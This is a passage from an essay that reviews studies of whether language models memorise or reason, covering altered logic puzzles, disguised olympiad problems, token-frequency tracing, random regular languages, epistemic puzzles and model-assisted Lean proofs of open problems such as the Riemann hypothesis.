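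Both models also coped better with rewording than with a change to the logic, and they got almost nothing right when the puzzle defined knights as liars and knaves as truthful. These failures count as memorisation in the score, which was about 0.8 for Llama 3 8B. But a model could fail in this way without remembering any particular puzzle, because knights are almost always honest in its training data. The score therefore can't be used to separate memory of one answer from a habit formed over thousands of examples.

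Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which puzzles a model had solved by memory and which by reasoning. They labelled a puzzle as memorised if the model failed an altered version of it, then trained simple classifiers on features of the text. The AUC was about 0.63 for models trained only on answers (guessing gives 0.5) and 0.79 for GPT-4o mini trained on worked solutions. Classifiers that used Llama's internal activations reached at best 0.70. Memorisation and reasoning may not be more separable than this, but the labels are also unreliable, because a single mistake on the altered version is enough to label a puzzle as memorised.

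The study therefore shows that these models did more than store answers. It doesn't show how a model arrived at any particular right answer. Llama 3 8B was also trained on the same puzzles up to 50 times, far more often than models are trained on most of their pretraining text, so the amount of memorisation in this study can't be used to estimate how much models memorise puzzles from the web.

### Disguising a problem

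Another approach keeps the logic of a problem and removes everything a model might recognise. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) disguised two logic grid puzzles that are all over the internet and reported a drastic drop in performance. They also made thousands of new grid puzzles, on which accuracy depended mainly on the number of items in the puzzle, and models with up to 70 billion parameters did little better than smaller ones. The famous puzzles had apparently made the models look more capable than they were.

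Khouja and colleagues used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Contestants see words or phrases in a language they don't know, with translations, and must work out enough of its grammar to translate new ones. The researchers disguised each language by swapping its letters consistently throughout the problem.

The letters in the disguised problems couldn't be swapped at random. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after a word whose last vowel is e or i, and *-suz* after o or u. The mouth forms the two vowels in each pair in a similar way, and a good contestant may notice this. A disguise can exchange one pair for another, but splitting a pair would make the rule much harder to find. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the disguised problems and found that the same steps still solved them.

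The best models scored about 59% on the original problems and 48% on the disguised ones. To check that the disguise worked, the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, so that a right answer could come only from knowledge, memory or luck. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. It answered some of the original questions by simply translating the English into Welsh.

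Leaked problems can't be the only cause of the 11-point drop, because scores also fell on problems from the 2025 competition that were still unpublished at the time. Knowledge of the languages probably accounts for much of it, since the drop tended to be larger for languages with more written material. Such knowledge is useful for translation, but it makes a problem unreliable as a test of reasoning.

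The disguise might also make a problem harder. The researchers randomly gave 172 people original or disguised versions of six problems, and performance was 5.7% lower on the disguised ones. They chose easy problems so that beginners had a chance, and the drop could be larger on hard ones. It could also be larger for a model, because unfamiliar spellings split into unfamiliar tokens.

Even if the whole drop in score came from losing memorised problems and knowledge of the languages, the best models kept about four fifths of their score, and they could not have got those answers by recognising the language or recalling the problem. The disguise removes the advantage of having seen copies or semantic duplicates of a problem, but a model can still use methods it learned in training. A model trained on descriptions of vowel harmony, the general name for rules like the Turkish one, can look for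 it in any alphabet, and a model trained on hundreds of olympiad solutions has seen examples of the kinds of rules the setters like.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Another approach is to look for the training text behind an answer. Ruis and colleagues looked for whole documents that influenced a model's answers, and found that those for simple arithmetic mostly showed the method, not the answer. This is evidence against the model looking answers up, but a method it picked up from many worked examples is still learned from text.

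Li and colleagues examined individual tokens in the written reasoning of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. For each token, they ranked the model's 20 most probable candidates and compared that ranking with how often each candidate occurs in the pretraining data next to, or together with, certain other words. A high rank correlation means that the model's preferences match how often the words occur together in the corpus. They calculated the correlation separately for three sources of those other words: the text immediately before the token, important words in the question, and important words earlier in the answer.

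In one example, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The correlation was 0.81 for the words immediately before the number, 0.24 for earlier parts of the answer and 0.03 for the question. The model seems to have written a common phrase instead of the result of its count.

The immediately preceding words were most often the main source of wrong tokens, accounting for up to 67% of them, depending on the task. This figure is less striking than it sounds because the main source is whichever of the three sources scores highest, even if all three scores are low. Three equally important sources would each account for a third of wrong tokens.

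The larger difficulty is that the right answer can also be the most common one in the corpus, as "4" is after "2 + 2 =". Li and colleagues found that memorisation often accompanied right answers on ordinary questions, but more often accompanied errors on rare ones. A high score shows that a token is what frequency alone would predict. Showing that frequency caused the model to choose it would require changing the frequencies and retraining the model, as Huang and colleagues did with their invented tasks.

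Memory was sometimes the better strategy. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the task was to capitalise book titles normally and when an unusual version required a capital on the last word.

| How the model answered | Normal capitalisation | Unusual capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| With written steps | 26.7 | 53.1 |

The model could reproduce familiar titles immediately, and writing out steps only gave it chances to make mistakes. On the unusual version, where remembering the title doesn't help, the steps did no harm and may have helped a little. Treating reasoning as good and memorisation as bad therefore doesn't fit the results on familiar titles, where the model did worse when it reasoned through the steps.

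### Languages drawn at random

All these problems were originally human puzzles, or at least types of puzzle that people had written about. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) avoided this by choosing problems at random from a complete list of simple ones, so that a familiar problem was no more likely to be chosen than any other.

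Each problem concerns a "language", a rule that accepts some strings of the letters a, b and c and rejects the rest. A machine with three internal states applies the rule. It can change state each time it reads a letter, and it accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. In one task, the model sees a string of 30 letters. Each letter except the last is followed by a 1 or a 0, which shows whether the machine would accept the string up to that point. The model has to supply the last digit.

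Take the rule that a string must contain an even number of a's, and this shorter example:

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

The string has six a's, so the missing digit is 1. One can also find it without knowing the rule, because the last three symbols are "a0a" and a 1 follows their only other occurrence. A 4-gram model, which does only this kind of matching, got 91% of the digits right across the random languages. Matching up to five symbols instead of three raised this to 93.5%. Trying every possible three-state machine gave 96.4%, which is about the best possible score because the string sometimes doesn't determine the answer.

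The language models did worse than the 4-gram program when they received only the string and a general request to continue it, with or without room for working. The researchers then gave them more information, either by saying that a three-state machine had produced the string or by describing an equivalent house with three rooms and doors between them. The table gives the better result for each kind of prompt, in percent.

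| Model | No explanation | With the structure explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 96.7 |

The last row doesn't support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that language models can't generalise to entirely new language tasks. Given an explanation of what kind of rule to look for, GPT-5 did as well as the exhaustive search. Asking it to work step by step without the explanation hadn't helped at all, so it had apparently failed to recognise that the problem was about a machine with states. In a second task, completing a string so that the machine would accept it, the explanation raised GPT-5's score from 78% to 88%. A 4-gram program scored 90% there and the exhaustive search 100%, so recognising the problem wasn't the only difficulty.

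Random choice rules out a canonical answer as the explanation for a success, and makes a familiar wrong answer an unlikely explanation for a failure. But it doesn't guarantee that every language is new, because there are only 78,786 of them and simple rules such as "ends in a" must appear in many textbooks. The researchers point out that machines with more states would produce enough languages for most of them to be certainly absent from any training set. GPT-5 and o3-mini also succeeded by applying standard ideas about such machines, so even here they relied partly on a method from the training data.

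### Reducing a new puzzle to an old one

GPT-5's results on the random languages resemble what *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) proposes about recent models in general. The paper argues that the choice between memorisation and reasoning is too crude. It describes "pattern-based reasoning", in which a model recognises a problem as a version of a familiar one and applies the familiar solution. Memorisation is the extreme case, in which the model has met exactly the same problem before. The alternative to pattern-based reasoning is to derive the answer from the details of the problem itself.

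The test used puzzles about what people know. In the classic one, some children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows if she is muddy herself. Suppose there are two children and you can see that the other is muddy. If she says in the first round that she doesn't know, you must be muddy too, because if you were clean she would have known that she was muddy.

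In the version of the muddy children puzzle where every child sees all the others, the answer follows a formula. If m children are muddy and the father has said that at least q are, the muddy children all know they are muddy in round m − q + 1, and the clean children know they are clean one round later. A model that has learned this formula can answer by subtraction instead of reasoning through each round.

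Gabay and colleagues told the puzzle through seven stories, three classic and four new, such as one about gymnasts who want to know whether they have reached a final. They then made a second set in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. This breaks the shortcut, because if the other muddy child can't see you, you can't learn anything about your own forehead from her "I don't know". Each set had 100 puzzles per story.

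When each character could see all the others, most of the models did about as well on the new stories as on the classic ones. This differs from Beyer and Reed's result with disguised grid puzzles. Perhaps these models were newer, or perhaps the gymnasts' story was easy to recognise because it still has an announcement and repeated rounds of questions. When characters could see only some of the others, accuracy fell sharply for every model. The researchers conclude that the models had relied on the familiar pattern and had only a limited ability to work out who knows what.

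That conclusion depends on the second set not being much harder in itself, but it is much harder. Gabay and colleagues argue that the same procedure solves both sets, by listing the possible situations and crossing out those that each answer rules out. In the second set, at least eight of ten people have the property in question, so the list starts with 56 situations. Crossing them out requires keeping careful track of ten people's different views over three rounds, whereas the first set can be solved by subtraction. Even a person who understood the puzzle perfectly would make more mistakes on the second set.

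Comparing stories within the second set avoids this problem because they all share the same logic. GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the classic ones, which suggests that familiar stories led it to use a solution that no longer worked. Malek and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced the chameleons with football fans. The smaller GPT-5 nano did better on the classic stories, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model did badly on all of them. Familiar patterns therefore mislead some models but are not the main obstacle for others.

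This account explains more than a simple choice between memorisation and reasoning does. It predicts that changing a problem's story should hurt performance little if the old solution still works, and that a small change to the logic can hurt it a lot. It also fits the riddle study, in which models answered straightforward questions as if they contained a trick. Its weakness is that almost any success can be called a reduction to a familiar problem if we choose that problem afterwards. Gabay and colleagues avoid this by naming the pattern in advance and building puzzles that break it. Anyone applying the account to another kind of problem would have to do the same.

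Reducing a new problem to a solved one is also a form of reasoning. When a programmer turns the MBPP task about 0s and 1s into a search for the largest sum, the clever part is seeing that this works. Saying that a model solves problems by reduction is a criticism only if the model applies the old solution without checking that the new problem allows it.

### Proofs that nobody had written

The solution to an open problem in mathematics can't have been in a model's training data, because no solution existed. AI systems have now solved some of the most famous open problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer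 can check every step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves that statement rather than a weaker one. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

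Other results make it unlikely that the Riemann proof was a single lucky case. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, also written out in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In October, the company released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The single-prompt results are in one way better evidence about the models than the Riemann proof, which took months of work with an expert, because a single prompt leaves little room for a person to supply the ideas.

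If memorisation means repeating a stored answer, these proofs refute the claim that language models only memorise. They also refute the weaker claim that models can only fill new numbers into a solution they have seen, because no template for the whole argument existed.

Alpöge's account of the proof, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doesn't show that models reason without help from their training data. The argument derives from one that the mathematician Stepanov used for an analogous problem about function fields, where the analogue of the hypothesis was already a theorem. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, so he steered the work toward a similar situation. By his account, Claude then went far ahead of him. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole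 numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, a known construction. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million.

According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao found on a first look that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large and well-documented areas. Anthropic likewise described an earlier result, which Claude had found while trying to prove the hypothesis, as extending mathematicians' ideas. The training data therefore had nothing on the top rungs of coverage but a great deal on the method rung. Gabay and colleagues' account would allow us to call this a reduction to known methods, but "reduction" would then also describe most of what human mathematicians do.

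A 17-million-line Lean proof written by a model is weak evidence that the model will handle a slightly changed puzzle. The proof has to succeed only once, and Lean rejects faulty steps, whereas someone who asks a chatbot an altered riddle gets one unchecked answer. If a model averaged one mistake per million lines and nobody checked its work, the chance of it writing 17 million lines without a mistake would be e⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 24 million. The length of the finished proof therefore reflects what the model and the checker can do together.

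Unlike a variant of a well-known riddle, an open problem also has no familiar wrong answer that competes with the right one. Claude had no known proof of the Riemann hypothesis to recite by mistake, for example. Success on open problems shows that a model can find an answer it could not have remembered, but not whether it will notice that a remembered answer no longer applies.

The studies of altered puzzles don't settle that for the newest models either, since they mostly tested older ones, often without letting them work at length. A more direct test would be to take a well-known theorem, change one condition so that it becomes false, and ask for a proof in a single attempt. For example, every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a largest value if the interval includes its endpoints, but f(x) = x has none if the endpoints are left out. A model that recites would give the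 standard proof anyway, whereas checking each step would reveal the one that fails.
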